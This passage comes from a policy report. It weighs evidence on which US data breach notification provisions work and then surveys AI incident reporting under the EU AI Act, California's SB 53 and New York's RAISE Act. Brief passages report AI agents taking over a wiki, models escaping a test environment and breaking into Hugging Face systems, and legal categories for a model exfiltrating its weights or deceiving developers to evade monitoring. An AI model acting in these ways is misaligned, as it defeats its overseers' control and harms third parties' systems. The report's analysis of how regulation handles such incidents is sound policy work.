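Customers who do nothing after a breach can also be acting sensibly. Of the 79 breaches that Acquisti and colleagues studied, 41 exposed Social Security numbers and 18 exposed credit card details. A credit freeze helps people whose Social Security numbers were exposed, but not those who had only their card details exposed. Their bank may already have replaced their cards. Low take-up of an offer is worrying only if the people who declined it were in danger and the offer would have helped them.

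A good notice should therefore make clear which data the company lost and what the recipient can do about it. Customers also care about how they learn of a breach. University of Arkansas' *After a Data Breach, How Should Companies Respond?* describes a survey in which nearly 1,000 adults considered hypothetical breaches at well-known companies. They expected the company to tell them itself, and promptly. Being vague may not help a company with investors either. Gatzlaff and McCullough's *The Effect of Data Breaches on Shareholder Wealth* examined 77 breaches from 2004 to 2006 and found that share prices fell further when companies were less forthcoming about the details. However, companies may have disclosed the least about the worst breaches, which would produce the same pattern.

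Share prices provide little evidence that investors react less as breach announcements accumulate. Acquisti and colleagues found no change in the market's reaction during the year after ChoicePoint's disclosure, when announcements became much more common, and Maréchal and colleagues found no clear trend between 2012 and 2022. Cate's warning that people would stop reading notices if they received too many is plausible, but neither result shows whether individuals became less likely to open a letter or freeze their credit reports.

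### Costs that do not depend on customers

Weak reactions could explain why studies have found only modest effects of breach notification laws. The laws will prevent little identity theft if few people act on the notification letters, and companies will not spend much to avoid a breach if customers and investors soon forget it. Richardson quotes a Sony security director who called accepting the risk of a breach a valid business decision and would not spend $10 million to avoid a possible loss of $1 million.

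A breached company can lose money even if every customer stays. Home Depot's warning to investors about the financial effects of its breach listed legal liabilities, litigation and repairs, but not lost customers. ChoicePoint paid $15 million in penalties, about a tenth of its 2005 earnings. The retailer BJ's was not fined after a 2003 breach, but affected banks sued it for a total of $13 million. Kamiya, Kang and colleagues' *What is the impact of successful cyberattacks on target firms?* (2018), an earlier version of their study, puts Target's expenses after its 2013 breach at $292 million, including legal settlements.

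Kamiya and colleagues also compared such costs with the loss of market value after 75 attacks, all chosen because share prices had fallen afterward. Direct costs explained only about 1 percent of the $104 billion lost, and the researchers attribute most of the rest to damaged reputations. This comparison exaggerates the difference in two ways. Some of the share prices would have fallen anyway, and choosing only attacks followed by a fall counts those losses as effects of the breach. The researchers had cost figures for only 21 of the 75 attacks and in effect counted the others as costing nothing. For those 21, direct costs were between 5 and 7 percent of the fall in value.

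Legal penalties made up about half of the itemised direct costs, at $613 million, while penalties from regulators came to just $2 million. However, Cybersecurity Dive reported that 23 of the 103 largest cyber incidents since 2015 had led to a government inquiry. The threat of being sued is uneven, because American courts often dismiss claims from people who can't show that a breach harmed them, whereas banks that have had to replace cards and refund customers can show a definite loss.

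How much security these costs justify depends on which of them managers take into account. Suppose that a company has a 2 percent chance of a breach each year and can halve it. The yearly benefit is

0.01 × cost of a breach

Maréchal and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Romanosky of more than 12,000 cyber incidents, which cost the affected firms a median of $170,000 and an average of $6 million. The large companies that Kamiya and colleagues studied lost an average of $495 million in market value.

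| Cost that managers consider | Cost of a breach | Yearly benefit of halving the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Median direct cost | $170,000 | $1,700 |
| Average direct cost | $6 million | $60,000 |
| Average fall in market value at a large company | $495 million | $4.95 million |

Direct costs alone would give this company little reason to do much more than encrypt its laptops. But if its managers expect shareholders to lose hundreds of millions of dollars, they should be willing to pay for a substantial security programme. The figures come from different groups of companies, and they overstate the laws' own effect because many of these costs would arise even without a notification law. Still, the company's incentive to invest in security depends heavily on whether the fall in share prices is real and lasting.

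Deterrence also depends on what managers expect before a breach, and they may expect worse than what happens. That may be partly why the security officers in the Samuelson Clinic's 2007 study gave the laws so much credit. Companies then had little experience of how customers would react, and ChoicePoint's difficulties were recent. Kamiya and colleagues found that boards paid more attention to risk after an attack on their own company, so a breach can still change a company's behaviour. But other companies have since had many chances to see that most customers stay. If fear of losing customers was an important part of the laws' early effect, that part has probably weakened, though companies still face the costs of lawsuits and notification.

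## Which provisions mattered, and how many breaches went unreported

Every state now has a breach notification law, but researchers can still compare the laws. Even if its customers stay after a breach, a company may fear a report to the attorney general or a lawsuit. Some provisions also affect how many breaches become public.

### Identity theft under different laws

Kesari estimated the effects of the basic duty to notify and of six other provisions, using the FTC's annual counts of identity theft reports from 2000 to 2020. He used synthetic control, as Murciano-Goroff did for California, because difference-in-differences is misleading if states were already on different trends. Synthetic control weights the other states so that their average matches the figures for the state being studied as closely as possible in the years before its law changed.

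In this invented example, State A adds a provision after the third year, while States B and C do not. The figures are identity theft reports per 100,000 people.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State B | 56 | 58 | 60 | 62 |
| State C | 40 | 54 | 68 | 82 |
| Three quarters B, one quarter C | 52 | 57 | 62 | 67 |
| State A | 52 | 57 | 62 | 63 |

The mix matches State A exactly for three years and then rises to 67, while State A rises only to 63, so the estimated effect is −4. Difference-in-differences would have given −1 using State B alone and −13 using State C alone.

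States added provisions in different years, so Kesari used a version of the method that builds a mix for each adopting state and averages the results. He left out states with fewer than five years of data before adoption, which excluded California's original law.

| Provision | Change in reports per 100,000 people | Percentage change |
|---|---|---|
| Basic duty to notify | −4.5 | −5.6% |
| Attorney general notice | −10.7 | −9.6% |
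| Notice to credit bureaus | −10.4 | −7.7% |
| Fixed deadline | −7.9 | −9.3% |
| Notice required if encrypted data are lost with the key | −15.7 | −11.5% |
| Private right of action | −3.7 | −3.4% |
| No harm threshold | +5.2 | +4.9% |

Kesari's estimate for the basic duty is almost the same as that of Romanosky and colleagues, who found no added benefit from strict laws. They tested several provisions as a bundle, whereas Kesari tested them one at a time, so he can't say which combinations work best.

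His estimates can't be added together either, because states often changed several provisions at once. On a single day in 2014, Florida introduced attorney general notice, credit bureau notice and a notification deadline, and Arizona did the same in 2018. The estimates for these three provisions therefore partly measure the same events.

Kesari gives no standard errors. Instead, he randomly assigned laws to states 500 times and reports that the real estimate was "close to the tail" of the estimates from those random assignments. He does not say how many of the random estimates were larger than the real one.

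The result for attorney general notice also depends heavily on which states Kesari includes. In Arizona, identity theft reports fell by more than 100 per 100,000 people relative to the synthetic comparison, about nine times the average fall. Kesari says he excluded states that adopted the provision after 2017, yet his results include Arizona, whose amendment took effect in August 2018. The overall estimate drops from about 10 percent to 8 percent without the states that had extreme results, and to 6 percent without the states whose synthetic comparisons matched poorly.

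A benefit of 6 percent is still plausible. Companies might improve their security to avoid an investigation, or officials might be better than companies at reaching victims. Attorneys general can also impose large costs, as when a group of them won a $148 million settlement from Uber over a data breach. But they have limited resources and concentrate on prominent cases. California's attorney general had 23 lawyers and a budget of $5 million for all consumer protection work.

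The largest estimate, for requiring notice when encrypted data is lost with its key, is harder to believe. Such losses are probably a small share of breaches, so this provision should not reduce all identity theft by 11 percent. Kesari suggests that it led more organisations to encrypt their data. But Miller and Tucker found that hospitals' use of encryption rose more in states with a blanket exemption for encrypted data, the kind this provision removes.

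Kesari also converts his estimates into money. He assumes that each theft costs the victim $1,300 and takes up 200 hours of their time, which he values at $28 an hour, and concludes that attorney general notice would save $243 million a year if it applied nationwide. The 200 hours is the top of the range he cites. He miscalculates the cost of having no harm threshold as $345 million, when his method gives $117 million.

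### What official publication changed

Many attorneys general do not publish the breach reports they receive, so notifying them does not by itself make a breach public. *More Than a Suspect* (Bisogni and Asghari, 2020) studied what happened in states where attorneys general did publish the reports, using data on 8,171 breaches and 3.9 million reports of identity theft across all 50 states from 2005 to 2017.

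The numbers of breaches and identity thefts had a correlation of 0.77 across states and years, mainly because large states have more of both. When Bisogni and Asghari divided thefts by population and breaches by the number of firms, the correlation fell to 0.23. The share of variation that the two measures have in common, which is the square of the correlation, fell from 59 percent to 5 percent. Breach lists usually record a company's home state, not its victims' states, so the 5 percent figure does not mean that breaches cause only 5 percent of identity theft.

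Bisogni and Asghari first tried difference-in-differences, but the results were consistent with anything from a 32 percent fall in known breaches to a 52 percent rise. They then used a Bayesian multilevel model, which gives each state its own baseline but pulls the baselines towards one another. This reduces the influence of random variation but assumes that the states are broadly alike. The ranges in brackets are 94 percent credible intervals, which means that, under the model, each has a 94 percent probability of containing the true effect.

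| | Change in known breaches | Change in identity theft reports |
|---|---|---|
| State has a notification law | +11% (−1% to +23%) | −2.5% (−5.5% to +0.5%) |
| Attorney general publishes notices | +28% (+16% to +40%) | No clear change |

The interval for identity theft includes zero, and Vaaler and Greenwood likewise found no significant long-term fall. Bisogni and Asghari suggest that later laws added little because national companies were already complying with earlier ones. States with laws had about a third of American firms in 2005 and 84 percent by 2008. Other influences on identity theft were larger. A rise of one percentage point in property crimes per person, from an average of 2.8 percent, was associated with an 11 percent rise in identity theft.

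Publication almost certainly revealed more breaches rather than causing them. The size of the increase is less certain, because Bisogni and Asghari used the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse list for 2005 to 2012 and, starting in 2013, a fuller one from the non-profit Identity Theft Resource Center. The second list draws directly on the letters that attorneys general publish, so the switch may have added more breaches in states that publish these letters than elsewhere.

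Bisogni and Asghari see the lack of a further fall in identity theft as good news, because it suggests that companies notify their customers whether or not officials publish the notice. But the result would be the same if publication failed to shame companies into improving their security. The result also seems at odds with Kesari's findings, because every state that publishes notices must first receive them. If attorney general notice reduced identity theft by 10 percent, some of that reduction should have appeared in the publishing states. But the model's estimate for publication is too imprecise to rule out such a reduction, and only nine states were publishing by 2017.

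### Estimating the breaches that stayed hidden

An earlier study from Delft University of Technology used differences between state laws to estimate how many breaches the public never heard about. *Estimating the size of the iceberg from its tip* (Bisogni, Asghari and van Eeten, 2017) divided breaches into four groups: those that became public, those that companies disclosed only to customers or officials, those they discovered but disclosed to nobody, and those they never discovered.

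The attorneys general of California, Maryland, New Hampshire and Vermont published breach notification letters. In 2014, these four states had 14 percent of American firms but about 40 percent of the known breaches. Unless companies in those states suffer far more breaches than companies elsewhere, many breaches in other states must never have become public.

To estimate how many, the researchers counted known breaches in 2014 and 2015 in each state and in each of five sectors. Their regression has the form

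log(expected known breaches) = log(number of firms) + sector effect + effects of the law's provisions

Because the equation uses logarithms, each provision raises or lowers the expected number by a percentage. The table gives the results with 95 percent confidence intervals. The last column leaves out finance and general business, the sectors with the most companies operating in several states.

| Provision | All sectors | Health, education and government |
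|---|---|---|
| Attorney general publishes notices | +43% (+7% to +93%) | +28% (−7% to +77%) |
| Attorney general notice without publication | +5% (−14% to +28%) | −12% (−29% to +11%) |
| Notice to credit bureaus | +34% (+11% to +61%) | +24% (+1% to +53%) |
| Harm threshold | −21% (−35% to −3%) | +2% (−19% to +28%) |
| Private right of action | +13% (−6% to +35%) | +18% (−5% to +46%) |

Suppose that a state with 30 known breaches has a harm threshold and requires no notice to anyone but the people affected. If it abolished the threshold, required notice to credit bureaus and published every notice, the model would predict

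30 × 1.43 × 1.34 ÷ 0.79 ≈ 73

known breaches, so about 43 are missing. Bisogni and colleagues made this calculation for every state and sector. They estimated that the public would have heard of 1,264 breaches in 2015 if all states had had these rules, compared with the 781 it did hear of. On that estimate, 38 percent of the breaches that strict laws would have revealed stayed hidden. Most of the increase came from publication and credit bureau notice rather than from abolishing harm thresholds.

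The calculation assumes that companies in the same sector have the same rate of breaches in every state, apart from a few differences that the researchers tested, such as crime and income. If Californian companies are larger or hold more data than companies elsewhere, they may have more breaches, and the model would wrongly attribute the extra reports to the state's law.

The model also assumes that the laws change how many breaches become known but not how many happen. Suppose publication prevents a tenth of breaches but raises the share that become known by 59 percent. Known breaches would then rise by only 43 percent, because 0.9 × 1.59 ≈ 1.43, and the model's estimate of how many had been hidden would be too low.

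The sizes of the known breaches offer some support for the estimate. The median known breach exposed 2,929 records in states that required notice to neither the attorney general nor credit bureaus. It exposed 6,000 in states that required notice to the attorney general but did not publish the notices or require companies to tell credit bureaus. States that published notices had the smallest medians, as one would expect if small breaches usually become public only through official publication. However, the list gave the number of records for only 55 percent of breaches.

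The result for credit bureau notice is harder to explain, because the bureaus do not normally publish what they learn. The researchers suggest that the bureaus may tell others, or that customers who hear from two sources are more likely to contact the press, but they could not test either idea.

None of this counts breaches that companies never discovered. Retailers and other general businesses had the fewest known breaches per firm, a ninth of the rate in health care and a twelfth of the rate in education. An unusually small share of the breaches they reported in the four publishing states involved employees accidentally exposing data. Bisogni and colleagues think that these businesses may not notice such mistakes. But a typical shop also holds far less personal data than a hospital or college, so it has less to expose.

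The figure of 1,264 therefore estimates only the breaches that strict laws would reveal, not all breaches, and it now looks low. The newer version of the Clearinghouse list has about 2,700 breaches a year for 2008 to 2021, with duplicates removed. Many of the "hidden" breaches were probably already in state records that nobody had yet combined.

The notification letters also cast doubt on Kesari's estimate that deadlines reduced identity theft by 9 percent. In the four publishing states, companies took an average of 44 days to notify people after discovering a breach. Most states with a deadline at the time allowed 45 days, which many companies would have met anyway, so the deadlines are unlikely to have had such a large effect. Kesari's synthetic comparisons also matched much worse on average for deadlines than for any other provision.

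### The right to sue

A profit-maximising company will spend on security until another dollar of spending reduces its expected losses by only a dollar. A private right of action, which lets victims sue, raises the cost of a breach, so the company should spend more on preventing one. Buckman, Hashim and colleagues (2019) therefore predicted in *Fool Me Twice?*, a University of Arizona working paper, that companies would have fewer repeat breaches where victims could sue.

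One study followed 4,622 organisations on the Clearinghouse list from 2005 to 2016, starting after each one's first breach, and compared each organisation's repeat breaches before and after its state's law changed. It tested the private right of action, attorney general notice, and exemptions for paper records, encrypted data and breaches unlikely to cause harm. Only the private right of action had a consistently significant effect. It reduced repeat breaches by 0.054 per organisation per year (confidence interval 0.017 to 0.091).

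Buckman and colleagues describe this as a 50 percent reduction from 0.108 repeat breaches a year, the rate their regression predicts for an average organisation under none of the five provisions. But the actual average in their data was 0.036, or one repeat breach every 28 years. A provision cannot prevent more breaches than happen, so the estimate can't describe a typical organisation in the data, and the 50 percent deserves little weight.

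Their main regression also does not adjust for changes that affected all states in the same year. When they added a steady time trend, the estimated reduction shrank to 0.039, with an interval from 0.002 to 0.076. A steady trend cannot capture the abrupt changes in the list's coverage that Avanzi and colleagues described, and those changes could easily account for the remaining reduction.

A private right to sue could also lead companies to hide breaches, which would lower the number recorded without any improvement in security. The Delft results show no sign of this. Known breaches were, if anything, more common in states with such a right. In many states, companies can be sued for failing to notify, which gives them a reason to disclose.

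Buckman and colleagues' results for the other provisions are too imprecise to be useful. The interval for attorney general notice runs from 0.08 fewer repeat breaches a year to 0.17 more. Both figures are several times the average number of repeat breaches. Buckman and colleagues also acknowledge that exemptions let companies keep breaches off the list.

Kesari's estimate of a 3.4 percent fall in identity theft is more believable, but Kesari gives no measure of its uncertainty. Neither study tests a strong right to sue. Most of the laws they cover let people recover only their actual losses, which are hard to prove after a breach. Since 2020 a separate Californian privacy law has allowed claims of at least $100 per record, but Buckman and colleagues' data end in 2016 and Kesari left California out of the 3.4 percent estimate.

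### When companies should have to notify

Many breaches harm nobody. An employee may email a customer list to the wrong client, who deletes it. Whether the company should have to tell its customers depends on what the notice is for. Verstraete and Zarsky (2021), in *Optimizing Breach Notification*, give four possible purposes: discouraging poor security, helping victims limit the harm, informing regulators and experts, and respecting people's autonomy. They argue that a rule designed for one purpose often works against another. Massachusetts, for example, forbids companies from telling customers how a breach happened, which may spare them some alarm but also leaves them less informed.

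If helping victims were the only purpose, a notice would be worth sending when

p × a × L > c

Here p is the chance that someone misuses the data, a is the chance that the notice leads the recipient to prevent the harm, L is the size of the harm, and c is the cost of the notice, including the recipient's time and attention. Suppose that misuse would cost the victim $500, that one recipient in ten would prevent it, and that each notice costs $2. The company should notify people if the chance of misuse is above 4 percent. A law that requires notice of every breach will produce many letters about breaches where the chance is lower, which risks the fatigue that Cate warned about.

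Under a harm threshold, the company that would bear the cost of disclosure also estimates the chance of misuse. If the true chance is 5 percent, an estimate of 3 percent can let it stay silent, and few outsiders could show that the estimate was wrong. New Jersey requires companies to keep a written record of such decisions for five years, but the record helps only if someone asks to see it.

The other purposes mostly favour a lower trigger. Regulators can learn from a breach that happened to cause no harm, and some people will want to know who has seen their data even if they can do nothing about it. A lower trigger could either improve or weaken security. It makes more breaches costly, but Verstraete and Zarsky stress that luck partly determines which companies suffer one, so the cost also falls on careful companies. A harm threshold gives companies a reason to take precautions, because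 they can avoid disclosure by limiting the damage a breach could do.

Kesari offers this as one explanation for his finding that identity theft rose by 5 percent in states without a harm threshold. He also suggests that having to investigate the risk of harm may lead companies to improve their security. But the finding rests on very few states. Apart from California and the District of Columbia, which acted in 2020, his list of laws without a threshold includes only those of Georgia, Illinois, Minnesota, New York, Tennessee and Texas. Most of these six states passed their first breach laws in 2005, so the estimate mixes the effect of having no threshold with the effect of having a law at all. More notices may also have led more victims to report thefts, though Kesari doubts this.

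He notes that a 2016 regression study by Richard Sullivan and Jesse Maniff found the opposite, that states with a harm threshold had more identity theft. Researchers also disagree about which states have a threshold. Vaaler and Greenwood count 30, while Bisogni and colleagues count 39.

The Delft study appears to show that companies use harm thresholds to avoid disclosing about one breach in five, but the effect disappears in health care, education and government. When the model estimates each sector separately, the effect is concentrated in retail and general business, where states with a threshold had about half as many known breaches. Companies may be using their discretion most in that sector, which has fewer federal rules. But the data assign each breach to the state where the company has its headquarters, and many large national companies are based in California, New York and Texas,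 which have no threshold on Kesari's list. That alone could produce much of the difference.

A law can also set different triggers for notifying officials and the public, and AI reporting laws could do the same. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to report breaches to a national regulator within 72 hours, but to tell the people affected only if the risk to them is high. The regulator can then check the company's judgement of that risk.

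It also produces many reports. The Dutch regulator received 20,881 in 2018, while the Identity Theft Resource Center recorded 1,244 breaches in the United States. Bisogni and colleagues argue that European companies report too much because regulators keep the reports private, so companies risk little by reporting when in doubt. They recommend that regulators publish the reports after a delay so that others can learn from them. But publication would also give companies a new reason not to file them.

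### Strength of the evidence

The table rates the evidence for each provision. "Known breaches" are those that became public, so an increase means people have more information, not that the law failed.

| Provision | Main findings | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney general notice | Identity theft 6 to 10 percent lower (Kesari); no clear change in known breaches without publication (Bisogni and colleagues) | Fairly weak: the estimate varies with the states included and has no confidence interval |
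| Official publication | Known breaches 28 percent higher (Bisogni and Asghari) or 43 percent higher (Bisogni and colleagues); no clear change in identity theft | Fairly strong that it reveals breaches; little evidence that it reduces harm |
| Notice to credit bureaus | Identity theft 8 percent lower (Kesari); known breaches 34 percent higher (Bisogni and colleagues) | Moderate for known breaches, though the reason is unclear; weak for identity theft |
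| Harm threshold | Identity theft 5 percent higher without one (Kesari); known breaches 21 percent lower with one (Bisogni and colleagues) | Weak: studies conflict, and the effect on known breaches is missing from three of five sectors |
| Private right of action | Identity theft 3 percent lower (Kesari); fewer repeat breaches (Buckman and colleagues) | Weak: the size of the effect on repeat breaches is implausible |
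| Notice if encrypted data are lost with the key | Identity theft 11 percent lower (Kesari) | Weak: the effect seems too large for the number of breaches involved |
| Fixed deadline | Identity theft 9 percent lower (Kesari) | Very weak: poor matching, and many companies already met the usual deadline |

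## What AI incident reporting laws require

Governments that make AI developers report incidents have to decide which incidents count, how soon they must be reported, who receives the report and what the penalty is for not reporting, as states did for data breaches. Their laws differ most from breach notification laws in who receives the report. A breached company must write to the people whose data it lost, while an AI developer usually has to inform only a government office, which keeps most of the report confidential.

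As of December 2026, two of these duties are fully in effect. The EU's applies to companies with the most capable AI models, and California's applies to frontier developers, the companies that train models above a set computing threshold. Similar duties in New York and Illinois begin on 1 January 2027. A wider EU duty covering AI systems used for sensitive purposes will have no practical effect until December 2027.

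### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024. Its most detailed rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants, banks use to assess borrowers, or manufacturers build into toys and medical devices.

Under *Article 73* of the Act, the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, must report any serious incident to the regulator in the country where it happened. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, quotes the definition. A serious incident is one in which an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to at least one of these outcomes:

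- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The word "indirectly" covers cases where a person acts on what the system produces. A system that ranks emergency calls could contribute to a death by ranking an urgent call too low, leading a dispatcher to delay the response. DLA Piper notes that many of the terms are vague or undefined, which has drawn broad criticism from industry.

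This harm threshold is stricter than those in most breach notification laws because the harm must have happened. A dangerous fault that an engineer catches before it causes harm is not a serious incident. The fundamental rights category is the broadest, since a hiring tool that unlawfully rejected women could qualify without injuring anyone.

The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused it, or was reasonably likely to have caused it, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The gravest cases have shorter limits. The provider can file an incomplete report first and add the rest later. It must also investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. The regulator then has seven days to take appropriate measures, and it must immediately notify the European Commission, the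 EU's executive.

Providers often can't see how customers use their products, so the Act also requires a customer that identifies a serious incident to tell the provider at once, and then the regulator. Breach notification laws have a similar rule for contractors.

The Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 in September 2025 and took comments until 7 November. The first aim of reporting in the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) is to give regulators early warning of harmful patterns. Another is for providers to take responsibility for their systems. The accompanying notice, the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), adds quick action and public trust. The notice does not list helping victims protect themselves, which was the original reason for breach letters.

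### When the high-risk rules apply

Article 73 was due to take effect in August 2026 along with most of the Act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main high-risk rules because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for listed purposes, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are part of regulated products.

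The reporting duty in Article 73 applies to nobody until December 2027. It covers only providers of high-risk systems, and the Omnibus postponed the section that determines which systems are high-risk, though it did not postpone Article 73 by name.

Even then, coverage will grow slowly. The Act will not apply to a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date unless its design changes significantly. A company that began selling a recruitment tool in 2026 and never redesigned it would not have to report serious incidents involving that tool in 2029. Providers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design has not changed. As newer products replace exempt ones, the number of reported incidents is likely to rise for several years even if AI systems cause no more harm than before.

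The Omnibus also changed who receives some reports. A company that makes both a general-purpose AI model and a high-risk system based on that model will usually report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the most capable models. The same applies to high-risk systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The AI Office must promptly pass the information it receives to the national regulator concerned. A German firm that builds a recruitment tool on another company's model will still report to a national regulator.

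The Omnibus removed machinery from the Act's ordinary high-risk regime and required the Commission to add equivalent requirements, including incident reporting, to the EU's machinery law by August 2028. For medical devices, Article 73 requires companies to report only infringements of fundamental rights, because device law already requires them to report injuries.

The penalty for failing to report also depends on the supervisor. The Act lists infringements that carry a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Failing to report under Article 73 is not on that list, so each member state will set its own penalty. For companies that the AI Office supervises, the Omnibus extends the same maximum to every infringement of the Act.

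### The most capable models

A separate duty in Article 55 covers AI models that can perform many kinds of task ("general-purpose" models) and carry "systemic risk". The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the duty, which is to track and document relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures, and to report it to the AI Office "without undue delay".

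This duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. The National Law Review confirms that the Omnibus did not change these dates. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

Article 55 does not define undue delay in days. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets deadlines for companies that sign up to its safety chapter. These deadlines resemble those in Article 73 but add a category for cybersecurity.

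| Event | Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Code of Practice (most capable models) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

Article 73's two-day limit also applies to a "widespread infringement", which broadly means a violation of EU law that harms people in several member states.

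The cybersecurity category includes the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run the model. It also includes a model copying its own weights out of the company's control. Neither event appears in the Act's definition of a serious incident, though both can be dangerous without injuring anyone. The Code therefore appears to cover some incidents that companies might not have to report under the Act alone.

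It also requires much more detail than a typical breach letter contains. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting* (2025) lists what a report must cover: the timeline, the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the model's role in them, the corrective measures and a root cause analysis. Companies must update the AI Office every four weeks until they resolve the incident, then file a final report within 60 days. They must also look for incidents in outside sources such as news reports and research papers, and give users and other companies a way to report problems.

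The Code is voluntary, so its fixed deadlines bind only companies that sign it. A company that declines to sign must still obey Article 55 but can show compliance in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

An early case shows how little outsiders learn from this system. In September 2026 the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a serious incident report after the company's AI agents took over a dormant German wiki. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that nobody had died, critical infrastructure had kept running, and filling a wiki with agents' messages hardly amounts to serious harm to property. The Commission did not say when it received the report or which provision OpenAI had filed it under. Reuters, cited by Hennis, reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about the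 episode for weeks before they disclosed it. Without the filing date, outsiders cannot judge whether the company reported without undue delay.

Hennis thinks filing may have been easier because signatories to the Code recognise that reporting an incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". But a company has other reasons to report an event that may fall below the threshold, especially when the press is already covering it, and we can't tell from one case which reason mattered.

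Hennis found that the Code mentions near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but didn't, in three places. Under these provisions, a company may have to reassess its safety framework, update its report on a model or reconsider which risks the model poses. Unlike serious incidents, near misses do not each require a separate report to the AI Office.

In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It wanted to know how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. This suggests that earlier reports were incomplete, though regulators often ask follow-up questions. The Commission can fine a company that violates Article 55 up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

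Lawyers still disagree about which incidents the duty covers. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into some systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required OpenAI to report the break-in, which it did, but may not cover similar incidents in future.

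### California

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. They must report any critical safety incident to Cal OES, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. The law recognises four kinds:

1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
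2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer in order to evade the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain conduct by the model, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

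Arnold and Llerena (2026) observe in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the first three kinds require actual harm, a condition that California's breach notification law does not have. A developer would therefore not have to report the theft of its most advanced model to Cal OES until someone had been hurt. Under the EU's Code, the developer would have five days to report a serious theft of this kind.

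The deception category can apply before any harm occurs, but developers must decide whether several conditions are met. They may not know whether a model deceived them or only made a mistake until they finish investigating. This difficulty mattered in 2026, when the break-in at Hugging Face raised the question of whether California's reporting trigger applied.

The statute, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, gives a developer 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report need only give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model. A developer that later discovers more may amend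 its report but does not have to.

Cal OES must review developers' reports. Members of the public can also report incidents through Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, but the office can choose whether to review those reports. Large developers use the same page to submit confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

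Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation and apply only to large frontier developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million. A smaller company that trains a model above the computing threshold must also report incidents, but it faces no fine under the law if it fails to.

Even for large companies, the maximum is small compared with the EU's. For a developer with $20 billion in annual turnover, 3 percent would be

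0.03 × $20 billion = $600 million

or 600 times California's maximum for one violation. These are upper limits, and neither figure shows what a regulator would actually charge a company for one missed report.

### What Californians will see

Incident reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so journalists and researchers cannot obtain them through a records request. Cal OES or the attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Before doing so, they must strongly consider any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security.

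From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must also produce an annual report of anonymous, combined information on the incidents it has reviewed. The office must leave out anything that would endanger trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The state's register of agency reports lists the legislature as the recipient (*Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*). CalMatters, a Californian news organisation, points out that the public will not learn which companies' models were involved.

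It will be hard to give useful detail about incidents while keeping developers anonymous. Very few companies train models above the threshold, so a description of an unusual incident could identify the developer, but other developers would learn little from a bare count of incidents. By contrast, when companies report data breaches, California's attorney general publishes their notification letters with the companies' names.

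A detailed account of how a model evaded its controls could help someone repeat the attack, which is a good reason for some secrecy. But that reason applies more to technical details than to the company's name or the fact that an incident happened.

Developers do have to publish general safety information, and large ones must post frameworks on their websites explaining how they manage catastrophic risks and respond to critical safety incidents. Voluntary disclosure was limited before the law took effect. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, told CalMatters that his group had studied 13 companies and only three regularly reported incidents.

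### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would soon rewrite it to match California's law more closely. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

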